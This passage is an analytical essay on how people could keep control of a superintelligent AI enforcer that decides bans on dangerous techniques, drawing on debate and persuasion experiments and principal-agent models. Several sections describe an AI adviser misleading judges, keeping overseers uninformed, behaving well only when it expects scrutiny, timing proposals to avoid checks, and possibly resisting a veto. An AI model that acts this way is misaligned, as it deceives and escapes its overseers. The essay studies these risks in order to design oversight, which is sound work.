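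*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest comparison of people working with AI against people or AI working alone. It combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) below whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, but better than people alone when people were stronger.

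Newer AI systems have not removed this loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but they fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

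An experiment with doctors shows the same pattern on a realistic task. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group that worked without it.

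These results are good evidence for letting an enforcer write its own list. When accuracy is the only aim and the AI is better at the task, giving people the final say has made results worse on average. But a ban also involves value judgments, which have no correct answer. We can also learn little from these averages about an adviser that tries to mislead. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they cannot show that the division caused the improvement. This gives some support to how the 1971 drug convention divides questions between WHO and the states.

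### Learning which adviser to trust

A committee might hope to learn from experience whether its enforcer is reliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people judge an AI's reliability this way. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered questions about physics, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Some of them then discussed five of the questions with an AI. For the first four, the AI either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question that the student had answered correctly and very confidently (95 per cent on average), and the AI argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of students who gave up their correct answer.

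| | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students never learned the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students trusted the consistently wrong AI about as much as the consistently right one, and the difference (38 versus 48 per cent) could be due to chance. With feedback, they learned to distrust the bad adviser, but two-thirds of those with a good adviser then made an error by following its advice. A committee whose enforcer had been right for years would be in a similar position when the enforcer first gave bad advice.

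A listing body would also get very little feedback on its decisions. If it bans fast folding and nobody dies of the poisons, the ban may have worked or the danger may never have existed. If it rejects a ban and disaster follows, it finds out too late. It could learn more from enforcer predictions that can be checked within weeks, such as which laboratory will discover a technique next. However, an enforcer could be accurate about those and still mislead the listing body about the bans that mattered most to the enforcer.

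Much of the persuasion came from the AI's arguments. Other students in the same experiment saw only a one-line message giving the AI's answer, without reasons. Across all conditions, 17 per cent of them gave up their correct answer, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation. A committee would normally, and rightly, ask for reasons before accepting a ban, but these students would have done better without hearing any reasons.

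In the researchers' first experiment, 123 students received feedback after every conversation. Those with the consistently wrong AI noticed that it was often wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. The researchers had instructed the AI to mislead them. The difference between error and deception would matter to a listing body, which could reasonably keep an enforcer that made honest mistakes but would need to switch off one that lied.

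This trust also does not seem to be a general respect for advisers. In a further experiment, Jones and colleagues found that participants followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent, and that a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones.

### Two AIs arguing before one judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, a method in which two AIs argue for opposite answers before a less informed judge. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than refuting one, so that the judge could reach the truth without knowing as much as either debater. Debate would give a listing body an opposing advocate, which the American surveillance court usually lacks.

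Early results were encouraging when the debaters had information that the judge did not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, debate each other, and found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate answers. But as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias*, judges who heard from a single adviser became less accurate as the adviser got stronger, because they agreed with it more often whether it was right or wrong. If this holds for far stronger systems, a lone superintelligent adviser with the wrong aims is about the worst case for a committee.

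In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people with strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and answered the judge's questions. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct half the time. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while the single adviser left it roughly unchanged, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

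In the single-adviser sessions, judges who started with the right answer kept it 49.3 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges who started with the wrong answer kept it 25.3 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for the right one. They were only about twice as likely to resist wrong advice as right advice. By the formula above, a committee with these rates would do better than one that always obeyed its adviser only if the adviser was wrong in more than a third of their disagreements. An enforcer that knew far more than the committee would rarely be wrong that often unless it was deliberately giving wrong advice.

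*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger AI, Claude Opus 4.5, and more obscure scientific subjects, which makes the experiment more like a committee learning about a new technique. Across all the experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement before and after hearing the arguments. Judges who read a debate chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before it and 57.6 per cent after. Judges who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be chance. Debate clearly helped, but judges who read one still chose the false statement about four times in ten, compared with five in ten for random guessing.

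The judges did better when the researchers grouped them and gave more weight to the votes of the confident ones. Their combined accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Discussion did not help small groups, whose accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent after they talked about the debate for three to ten minutes. The accuracy of panels of three AI judges fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent when they had to agree. A listing body that tries to decide by consensus, as the chemical weapons conference does, might judge technical claims better if each delegation first voted in private. The evidence for that is thin, because diplomats negotiate over interests as well as facts.

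Recchia and colleagues had less success with a similar method. They gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), and let them question a language model. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75 per cent of the questions they were given. The participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, so they would have done better by copying the model. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both answers. This group did better on the questions that the model got wrong, but not significantly better overall.

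In 72 conversations, a participant reached the right answer although the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer this time. In 40 others, the participant noticed the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several questions. A more capable system would probably contradict itself less, which would make its errors harder to catch.

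In a second study, the same researchers gave 106 freelancers much more time. Each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read the AI's answer, which was again right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the AI. That group got 73 per cent right and the others 74 per cent. Research made both groups more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Giving delegates more time and a reading list would therefore not guarantee better decisions, especially if the enforcer wrote the list. Both studies used models from 2023, so participants today would have a more capable adviser.

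Engels and colleagues (2025) measured oversight in four games, at different gaps in strength between the overseer and the system it oversees. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate did best of the methods in that study at a given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

Debate would also be hard to arrange for a single superintelligent enforcer. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, the two sides were copies of the same model and argued the positions the researchers assigned them. A listing body would have to build a second system as capable as its enforcer, which many people would consider too dangerous, or rely on the enforcer to argue properly against its own proposal. The judge would also not hear any fact that both sides left out.

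### How an AI out-argued champion debaters

Delegates may also face an adviser that tries to persuade them to vote a particular way. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. Listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. One group of persuaders was 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved listeners 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved listeners 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers, who also received the topics in advance, moved listeners 5.9 points less than the AI did.

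The AI also did better when real money was involved. In another experiment, 18 canvassers and an AI tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's main advantage seems to be the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI only tied with debaters who had received eight hours of coaching on how to beat it.

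The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. Knowledge of the issue gave some protection, but the AI kept most of its advantage over human persuaders even among better-informed listeners.

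A listing body could use these results to write its rules of procedure. It could limit the length of the enforcer's submissions and delay its replies, which would take almost no effort. However, the limit would also make correct warnings less convincing, so the committee might accept wrong advice less often but overrule correct advice more often. Even under such a limit, an AI would still argue as well as a champion debater, and a superintelligent AI would presumably argue much better.

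Delaying the vote would probably help as well. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. But five months is a long time to leave fast folding legal, and an enforcer could repeat its arguments the day before the vote.

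These listeners were members of the public who agreed to take a survey, and they were not accountable for their opinions. Delegates vote on instructions from their governments, so they are harder to persuade in a single conversation. But the enforcer would then have reason to persuade the ministers who write those instructions, and it could talk to all of them at once.

### Forming a view before hearing the advice

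A simple protection is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), measures that withhold the advice or require a first judgment have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three measures of this kind failed in an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed most clearly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

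The order in which people see information also matters outside logic puzzles. *First Impressions* (2026) studied shoppers who read customer reviews and an AI summary of them. The summary had more influence when shoppers saw it first. When they had already read the reviews, it often did not change their opinion. This resistance is useful if the summary is misleading, but a committee that has made up its mind may also ignore an AI's correct warning.

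Answering before consulting the AI is not enough protection by itself. Jones and colleagues made every student answer and state a confidence level before they consulted it, and many still gave up answers they had been almost sure of. Participants in the studies by Recchia and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues also answered first. None of these experiments included a group that did not answer first, so they cannot show how much worse people would have done without this step.

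*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with doctors that compared workflows in which an AI gave either the first or the second opinion on a diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both workflows improved on conventional resources, but the trial did not show that doctors working with the AI did better than the AI alone. Changing the order may therefore reduce some errors without giving people a reliable way to improve on the advice of a more capable AI.

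*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A listing body could therefore require the enforcer to support each proposal with evidence that the body's own scientists can verify, such as a short experiment on a harmless relative of the poison. Some true warnings would fail this test because no such experiment exists, so the body would have to decide in advance whether to reject warnings it can't verify or take them on trust.

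A first vote leaves a useful record even when it does not improve the decision. If delegates voted before and after each submission, outsiders could count how often the enforcer changed the delegates' minds and later check some of those reversals. A committee that reversed itself every time would probably have lost real authority over the list. But a first vote on fast folding would mean little if delegates had learned of the technique only from the enforcer's proposal. They would first need an account from scientists who had examined the technique without the enforcer's help.

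## How a better-informed enforcer can come to decide the list

A listing body can lose control of its list even when everyone follows the rules. Delegates may approve a proposal because checking the facts themselves would take more effort than they think it is worth, or accept a stricter ban than they want because the enforcer offers nothing milder. Economists have modelled both situations for company boards and school budgets. Their models can be used to estimate roughly how much control the body loses and how much the usual remedies would restore.

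### Why a good adviser gets less scrutiny

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike at first. Here the superior is the listing body, the subordinate is the enforcer, and the projects are different possible entries for fast folding. The body investigates and learns the facts with probability *E*, and the enforcer does so with probability *e*. If the body knows the facts, it adopts the entry it likes best, whatever the enforcer recommends. If only the enforcer knows them, it recommends its own favourite, and the body rubber-stamps the recommendation. If neither knows, nothing goes on the list.

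A third number, *a*, measures how closely the interests of the body and the enforcer agree. In the simplest version, *a* is the probability that both would choose the same entry, and the enforcer's preferred entry is worth nothing to the body when their choices would differ.

Give the body's best entry a value of 1, and suppose that investigating costs *E*²/2, so that each further bit of certainty costs more than the last. The body's expected gain is

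*E* + (1 − *E*)*ea* − *E*²/2

The first term covers the cases in which the body finds out for itself, the second those in which it relies on the enforcer, and the third is the cost of looking. Slightly more investigation is worth 1 − *ae*, because the body would have got *ae* anyway by trusting the enforcer. It costs *E*. The body therefore stops where the two are equal:

*E* = 1 − *ae*

The enforcer's advice settles the cases in which the enforcer knows the facts and the body does not. Their share is (1 − *E*)*e*, which works out as *ae*². (Aghion and Tirole assume that the last step to complete certainty is infinitely expensive. The simpler cost used here gives the same pattern.)

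| | Weaker adviser | Stronger adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the body (*a*) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Enforcer's chance of knowing the facts (*e*) | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Body's chance of knowing the facts (*E*) | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Cases that the enforcer's advice settles | 12.5% | 88% |
| Cases in which neither knows | 12.5% | 1% |
| Body's expected gain | 0.53 | 0.90 |

With the stronger adviser, the body finds out the facts for itself in only about one case in nine. The delegates check less because checking would seldom change their decision, not because anyone has been lazy or lied. Their expected gain is much higher than with the weaker adviser. Control lost in this way "is not taken; it is given away", according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of advanced AI.

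The stronger adviser also gets its way against the body's interests slightly more often, in 8.8 per cent of all cases compared with 6.3 per cent. It disagrees with the body far less often, but the body hardly ever catches it when it does.

A listing body loses more control over its decisions when it has more entries to consider. Aghion and Tirole let the superior oversee several matters at once, and under the assumption used here about the effort of learning, a body with ten entries is only a tenth as likely to learn the facts about each. The weaker adviser's share of decisions then rises from 12.5 to 46 per cent, even if it knows no more than before. Claims that are harder to check have the same effect, because they also increase the effort needed to learn the facts.

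Adding more states may not help. If two states split the benefit of a good entry equally, each has a reason to leave the investigating to the other. With the weaker adviser, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one of them learns the facts, compared with 75 per cent for a single body that keeps the whole benefit. States with conflicting interests may do better, since each has a reason to distrust the others' conclusions, as Russia and its opponents did over the Novichok agents. But Aghion and Tirole note that a subordinate can sometimes play several superiors off against one another.

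A subordinate may have a reason to keep its superior ignorant. In the model, an informed body gives the enforcer what it wants whenever their interests agree, while an uninformed body does so whenever the enforcer knows the facts. The enforcer therefore gains from a better-informed body only if *a* is greater than *e*. For the stronger adviser, *a* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.99, so it does a little better if the delegates stay uninformed. An adviser with the formal right to decide has no such motive, because nobody can overrule it. This is a problem for anyone who wants people to keep the list, since their right to overrule the enforcer may be what stops it from explaining itself.

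All this assumes that the body knows *a*, but it can only guess. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. An enforcer trained like this might agree with the body in every case it expected somebody to examine. Suppose *e* is 0.99, and the delegates believe that *a* is 0.9 when it is really 0.5. They investigate as little as before, and the enforcer gets its way against their interests in 44 per cent of all cases. If they knew the true value of *a*, they would investigate much more and reduce this to about 25 per cent.

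### Why the body accepts 6 when it wants 3

Knowing all the facts would not fully protect the listing body if the enforcer controlled the proposals. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled votes in which everyone is perfectly informed and an official makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Their main example was a school superintendent who wants the largest budget that local voters will pass.

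In a hypothetical example, the strictness of controls on fast folding runs from 0 (no controls) to 10 (a total ban). The body wants 3, which might mean a licence for hospitals. The enforcer wants 8, perhaps because its instructions are to prevent mass poisoning and nobody blames it for late vaccines. If the body makes no decision, the level is 0. The body dislikes too much strictness as much as too little.

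The enforcer proposes 6. The body dislikes 6 as much as 0, since both are three points from what it wants, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. (If indifference weren't enough, the enforcer could propose 5.9, which the body would prefer to 0.) The hospitals end up with twice the strictness that the delegates wanted, even though the delegates voted freely and understood the choice.

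Now suppose that a basic control at level 2 applies whenever the body fails to decide. Without a decision, the body is then only one point away from what it wants, so it rejects anything above 4. The enforcer has the same aims and still has a monopoly on proposals, but it gets two points less.

When they published their paper, Romer and Rosenthal were still preparing to test this in Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval to spend above a legal amount tied to the district's 1916 spending. In many districts that amount was zero. The model predicts that these districts would spend more, other things being equal, because rejecting a budget would leave their schools with no money.

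A default that is too strict also favours the enforcer. If the level stays at 5 without a decision, the enforcer can keep it there by proposing nothing, even though every delegate would prefer 3. The coca leaf review ended much the same way, with no proposal for the states to vote on.

The model covers only one vote. A body that could tolerate a delay might reject 6 and hope for a better offer, and the enforcer might then offer a lower number, since it also dislikes having no controls. But fast folding stays legal while the body waits, so the threat to hold out is weak for the technologies that matter most.

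### Advice from an expert who wants something

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) examines how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert whose preferences differ from its own. The expert knows an exact figure but in equilibrium reports only which of several ranges it falls in. In general, the closer their preferences, the more the decision-maker can learn.

Suppose, for example, that the danger of a new technique is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. The body wants a level of control equal to the danger, and the enforcer wants one point more. If the body believed exact figures, the enforcer would add a point to each, so the body would stop believing them. Under the usual assumption that a mistake twice as large is four times as bad, the most informative advice the body can still believe consists of two messages, "below 3" and "above 3". The body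 responds with a control level of 1.5 or 6.5. At a danger of exactly 3, the enforcer wants 4, which is equally far from both levels, so it gains nothing by misreporting in either direction. If the enforcer wanted 2.5 points more than the body, the body could learn nothing from its messages.

This applies to claims that the body cannot check. A superintelligent enforcer might measure the danger very precisely and still be able to tell the delegates only whether it is high or low, because they would be right not to believe a more precise figure.

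### Speed, incomprehension and an enforcer that means well

Better alignment would not give the delegates back their control. If *a* and *e* are both 1 in Aghion and Tirole's model, *E* is 0 and the enforcer's advice settles every case. Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that people could not keep meaningful control of even a perfectly aligned superintelligence, because it would think too fast and too deeply for them. He defines meaningful control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

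Aguirre compares humanity to a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company works for 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. Her staff cannot stop work every time they need a signature, so they find well-meaning ways around her and gradually move as much authority as they can to people who are awake, as Clark (2025) explains in his newsletter, *Import AI 435*. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, finds this "quite persuasive".

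At that speed, an enforcer would have 49 years' worth of work to do during the 360-day procedure for listing a chemical weapon. It would have to settle many questions before the entry took effect, and it might call its answers interpretations, temporary measures or technical guidance. If those answers had become settled practice by the time delegates returned, the delegates would find them hard to undo.

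Still, a listing body has to make far fewer decisions than a chief executive. It might decide on 50 entries a year and leave the enforcer to apply them a million times a day. The newsletter Understanding AI draws this distinction for warfare, and predicts that AI systems will take over tactical choices while generals keep the strategic ones, such as what kinds of targets to attack. A reader objected that this assumes a limit on AI's intelligence. The objection is probably right if the argument is that people will remain better than AI at strategy, but it is weaker against the view that people should choose the targets because they have to answer for them.

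The pressure to give up control would also be weaker than in business. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture by Dean Ball, describes owners who give up control because human involvement only slows a company down and its competitors will not wait. A worldwide enforcer has no competitor, so a listing body could leave it idle for a week without losing customers, though the delay might allow a city to be destroyed.

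Delegates' inability to understand a technique is a harder problem than the enforcer's speed. The computer scientist Conitzer tests ideas about alignment by imagining humans who serve ants. Even a devoted human would struggle to consult ants about a dam or a vaccine, because ants have no concept of either. One possible lesson, he writes, is that many proposals for aligning AI fall terribly short for a system that far above us. Another is that their supporters have a smaller gap in mind. If the gap is small, delegates can ask about a technique and understand the answer. If it is as large as the gap between humans and ants, they can vote only on the enforcer's translation of the technique into terms they understand.

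Aguirre accepts that control might be possible in principle. Developers might achieve it with formally verified systems, which are mathematically proven to obey certain limits, if they worked with extreme care and increased the systems' abilities gradually. He thinks this would require almost completely reversing current practice.

### Would it matter if the enforcer decided?

Even if the enforcer comes to decide the list in this way, it is not obvious that people have lost anything, just as patients do not obviously give anything up by following a good doctor's advice. In the table above, the body gains more from an adviser that settles 88 per cent of its cases than from one that settles 12.5 per cent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control mainly as the ability to set and achieve goals, rather than to direct what other things do. By that standard, delegates who want hospitals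 to have vaccines and nobody to die of folded poisons may have more control when a reliable enforcer writes the entries.

The comparison with a doctor works as long as patients can tell good doctors from bad ones and can change doctors. A body that has followed its enforcer for 30 years has little evidence of when the enforcer was wrong, and its own scientists may have retired without replacement. The definition also has two parts, and an enforcer that advised people on what to want, as well as how to get it, could choose their goals and still leave them achieving all of them. Deference is therefore a reasonable policy if the body can still find out whether *a* has fallen, and risky otherwise.

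#### A veto that people seldom use

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the formal right to decide seems to add very little to the body's expected gain when the body has the stronger adviser. If the body gave that adviser the right and nothing else changed, the body's expected gain would fall only from 0.897 to 0.891. With the weaker adviser, it would fall from 0.53 to 0.38.

But the small figure depends on the assumption that no proposal is worse than doing nothing. Suppose that one recommendation in 1,000 would do the body a hundred times as much harm as a good entry does good. A veto that stopped half of these would prevent an average loss per decision of 0.05 times the benefit of a good entry, about eight times the earlier value of the formal right. A superior can also reserve its attention for proposals that would do real harm. In an extension of the model, Aghion and Tirole describe bosses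 who build a reputation for stepping in only in such cases, which encourages subordinates to show initiative on everything else.

The delegates would not always need to understand a proposal to stop it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) distinguishes comprehension, instruction and control, and uses "control" to mean the ability to keep or regain command of a situation, especially when people can no longer understand the system or instruct it in the normal way. For example, unplugging a machine overrides every other instruction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that people can have effective control without manually approving every action, and that limited permissions and rehearsed responses can provide much of it. It adds that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential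 services without it. If the enforcer also ran the hospitals' safety systems, the delegates might never dare to use their veto.

The machine also has to accept the veto. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares this to a constitution under which the more capable party agrees that others can narrow or revoke its mandate. It is an open question whether anybody can build a system that keeps to such an agreement when it is able to resist. Past success would not settle the question. *Who Can Say No?* cites a warning from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI that preventing a critical incident now gives no assurance of control over more capable systems.

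#### Checking an answer and finding one

A proof can be much harder to find than to check. If the same is true of evidence about dangerous technologies, a large gap in knowledge need not mean a low *E*. Aghion and Tirole call information *hard* if the other side can verify it without effort or expense once somebody has presented it, and *soft* if the other side can only treat it as a suggestion. When information is hard and one of the possible projects would do harm, even an ignorant superior has some power, because the superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate presents evidence that rules the harmful one out.

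One secure laboratory can fairly reliably verify a claim that fast folding can make a particular poison, by following the recipe and testing the product. But no number of failed attempts can prove that nobody could use a technique to make a poison. A listing body could therefore check many of the enforcer's reasons for adding an entry, but far fewer of its reasons for deleting one or never proposing one. The enforcer would keep most of its power over what stays off the list. Dishonest silence about a weapon would be especially hard to detect if the enforcer wanted to use the weapon itself.

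#### How much risk to accept

How to weigh vaccines against poisonings is a value judgment, so the listing body could make it in advance. For example, it could order a ban on any technique with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing a million people, unless the technique is expected to save more people than it kills. The enforcer would then estimate the risk and the number of lives saved.

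This leaves the delegates a real choice, one they can make without knowing any chemistry. But an enforcer that favours a ban only has to report one chance in 9,000 instead of one in 11,000, and nobody could tell the difference. The delegates might also have chosen the wrong threshold. Understanding AI points out that people often give better feedback on a concrete proposal than they can in advance. A rule that seemed sensible in the abstract may look different when it closes a children's hospital. The body would therefore need to review some individual bans as well as the threshold, and would again be judging cases on the enforcer's evidence.

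### Testing the remedies

Suppose the body hires a second adviser, who is honest and learns the facts half the time, independently of the enforcer. Suppose also that the body has to start investigating before it hears from this adviser. The share of cases that the stronger enforcer settles then falls from 88 to 47 per cent. But the weaker enforcer's share rises from 12.5 to nearly 16 per cent, because the body expects help and halves its own efforts. The body still makes better decisions overall, but if it wants to keep its independence, it would have to protect its research budget from the argument that somebody else is already checking.

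A second adviser is hard to make independent. Two advisers with the same training may miss the same things, and one that gets its data from the enforcer adds almost nothing. The second adviser also has to be capable enough to follow the subject. The blog post *Being Against Handoverism* says that the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, so that people stay in control and the well-behaved systems stay ahead of the rest. The post agrees that the present course leads to a loss of control, but says that Barak's plan needs a cap on the pace of progress that nobody knows how to impose. In experiments on AI debate, human judges still often chose the false answer after hearing both sides, which is another reason not to expect too much from a second adviser.

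A rule could require the body to investigate a random 30 per cent of cases, however much it trusts the enforcer. With the stronger adviser, the body would otherwise investigate 11 per cent. If the enforcer is as trustworthy as the body thinks, the rule wastes effort and lowers the expected gain by about 0.02. If *a* is really 0.5, the rule raises the expected gain by about 0.06. On these figures, the rule is worth adopting if the body thinks there is at least a one-in-four chance that it has misjudged the enforcer to that extent.

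That calculation leaves out the sample's main benefit, which is an estimate of *a*. If the delegates fully investigated 100 random proposals, they would expect to disagree with the enforcer on about ten if *a* was 0.9, and on about 50 if it was 0.5. No other remedy measures *a* so directly. The sample works only if the enforcer can't predict which proposals the body will investigate, and if people can reach their own conclusions on most of them. The body should record proposals that nobody can resolve as a separate result. If their number rose steadily, the body would know it was losing control even if it never caught an error.

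*Entries that expire.* Expiry dates could strengthen an enforcer that never proposes a deletion, even though they seem to guard against one. In 1976 the US Congress was considering a bill to review every federal programme from a base of zero at least once every five years. Romer and Rosenthal argued that this could strengthen the agencies, because a legislature unwilling to lose a programme altogether will accept a larger budget than it wants, as long as the agency still writes the proposal.

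The same could happen to a ban at level 3. If it expires to 0 and only the enforcer may draft the renewal, the enforcer can propose 6 and get it. An entry at 8 that nobody needs any more would rightly lapse, so expiry helps remove old bans, but it is risky when a ban is still needed. The body could prevent this by voting first on renewing the existing text unchanged, or by letting any delegation propose an amendment. However, Romer and Rosenthal show that open competition between proposals can cycle, with every option losing to some other, whereas a single take-it-or-leave-it offer always produces a decision.

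A default rule chosen in advance can reduce the advantage the enforcer gets from its monopoly on proposals. In the example above, raising the default from 0 to 2 brought the result down from 6 to 4. A default of 3 would bring it to 3 and eliminate the advantage. Romer and Rosenthal recommend the same approach for government budgets. For new biological techniques, the default might be that only licensed hospitals and laboratories may use them until the body decides otherwise.

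However, the delegates can set the default at 3 only if they know they want 3. They must also choose it before anyone has invented the technique, so they will set it too high for some inventions and too low for others. When it is too high, the enforcer can keep a harmless technique restricted by never raising the subject, so this remedy needs a second rule that lets someone else propose changes. Together, the two rules are probably the least demanding protection on this list, because they need no superhuman adviser and very little investigation.

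None of the three models includes interpretation, but it could change their results. If the delegates get their licence for hospitals at level 3 and the enforcer then decides that a "hospital" must have its own poisons laboratory, the real level may be 6. A separate court or panel with final authority over interpretation would prevent this, as long as companies and hospitals could bring cases to it. If only the enforcer could refer cases, the panel would hear only the questions that the enforcer found doubtful.

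The panel would have its own *E*, since the enforcer would know more than its members too. But the panel would have one advantage over the delegates, because many disputes about wording require less science than the decision to ban. Whether a two-day kit that skips one stage still counts as fast folding depends partly on what the delegates meant, so the panel would be wise to ask them about that rather than the enforcer.

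Aghion and Tirole suggest finding out who gets lobbied as another way to notice a loss of control. If the makers of folding kits stop sending lobbyists to the delegates and start sending them to the enforcer's engineers, the makers have probably worked out that the enforcer now decides the list.

### The danger that is not on the list yet

Every remedy so far takes time, and the enforcer may see a danger that nobody has listed. Suppose it reads three harmless papers one morning and works out that combining their findings would produce a poison that spreads through the air. A laboratory in another country has ordered the equipment and will probably make the same discovery by that evening, but the listing body does not meet until March.

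An enforcer that may act only on listed dangers has to watch for them, as Goertzel's nanny with a list would. If it may act on any danger it considers serious enough, the list only records the cases where people and the machine happened to agree.

Even with a faster vote, the enforcer can still end up deciding the list. In a version of Aghion and Tirole's model in which delay does harm, the superior investigates less the more urgent the decision is, and if it trusts the subordinate enough, it approves without investigating. Similarly, in Romer and Rosenthal's model, if doing nothing means a catastrophe, the body prefers even the strictest ban to no decision, so the enforcer can obtain the full 8. An emergency session on Monday afternoon would probably approve whatever the enforcer asked for, and would be right to do so if the poison was real.

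The enforcer might also choose when to report. Aghion and Tirole note, without modelling it formally, that a subordinate whose favourite project does not suit the superior may gain by proposing it late, when the superior has less time to check it. They add that a late proposal might deserve extra attention. In a real emergency, the delegates could not give a late report that extra attention. They could check afterwards when the enforcer first knew, if it keeps records it can't alter.

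The remaining option is to let the enforcer act first and have people review the action later. Aghion and Tirole call this *contingent delegation*. The subordinate needs no prior approval, and the superior reverses a decision afterwards only when leaving it in place would do more harm than undoing it. The delegates can easily reopen a laboratory that the enforcer has locked and left without power for a week, but if the enforcer has burned it down, the review is a formality. A listing body that expects such emergencies should therefore restrict the enforcer to measures that are easy to undo, and have them lapse unless the body confirms them, as emergency changes do after thirty days in the draft treaty on superintelligence. It could also forbid the enforcer to renew a lapsed measure on the same grounds.

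These limits protect the laboratory more than the listing power. On the Monday, the enforcer would still decide alone whether the three papers were dangerous, which building to close and what to tell the scientists inside. The delegates could lift the closure a week later, but they could not judge whether that was safe without knowing how to make the poison, and the enforcer would have good reason not to tell them.
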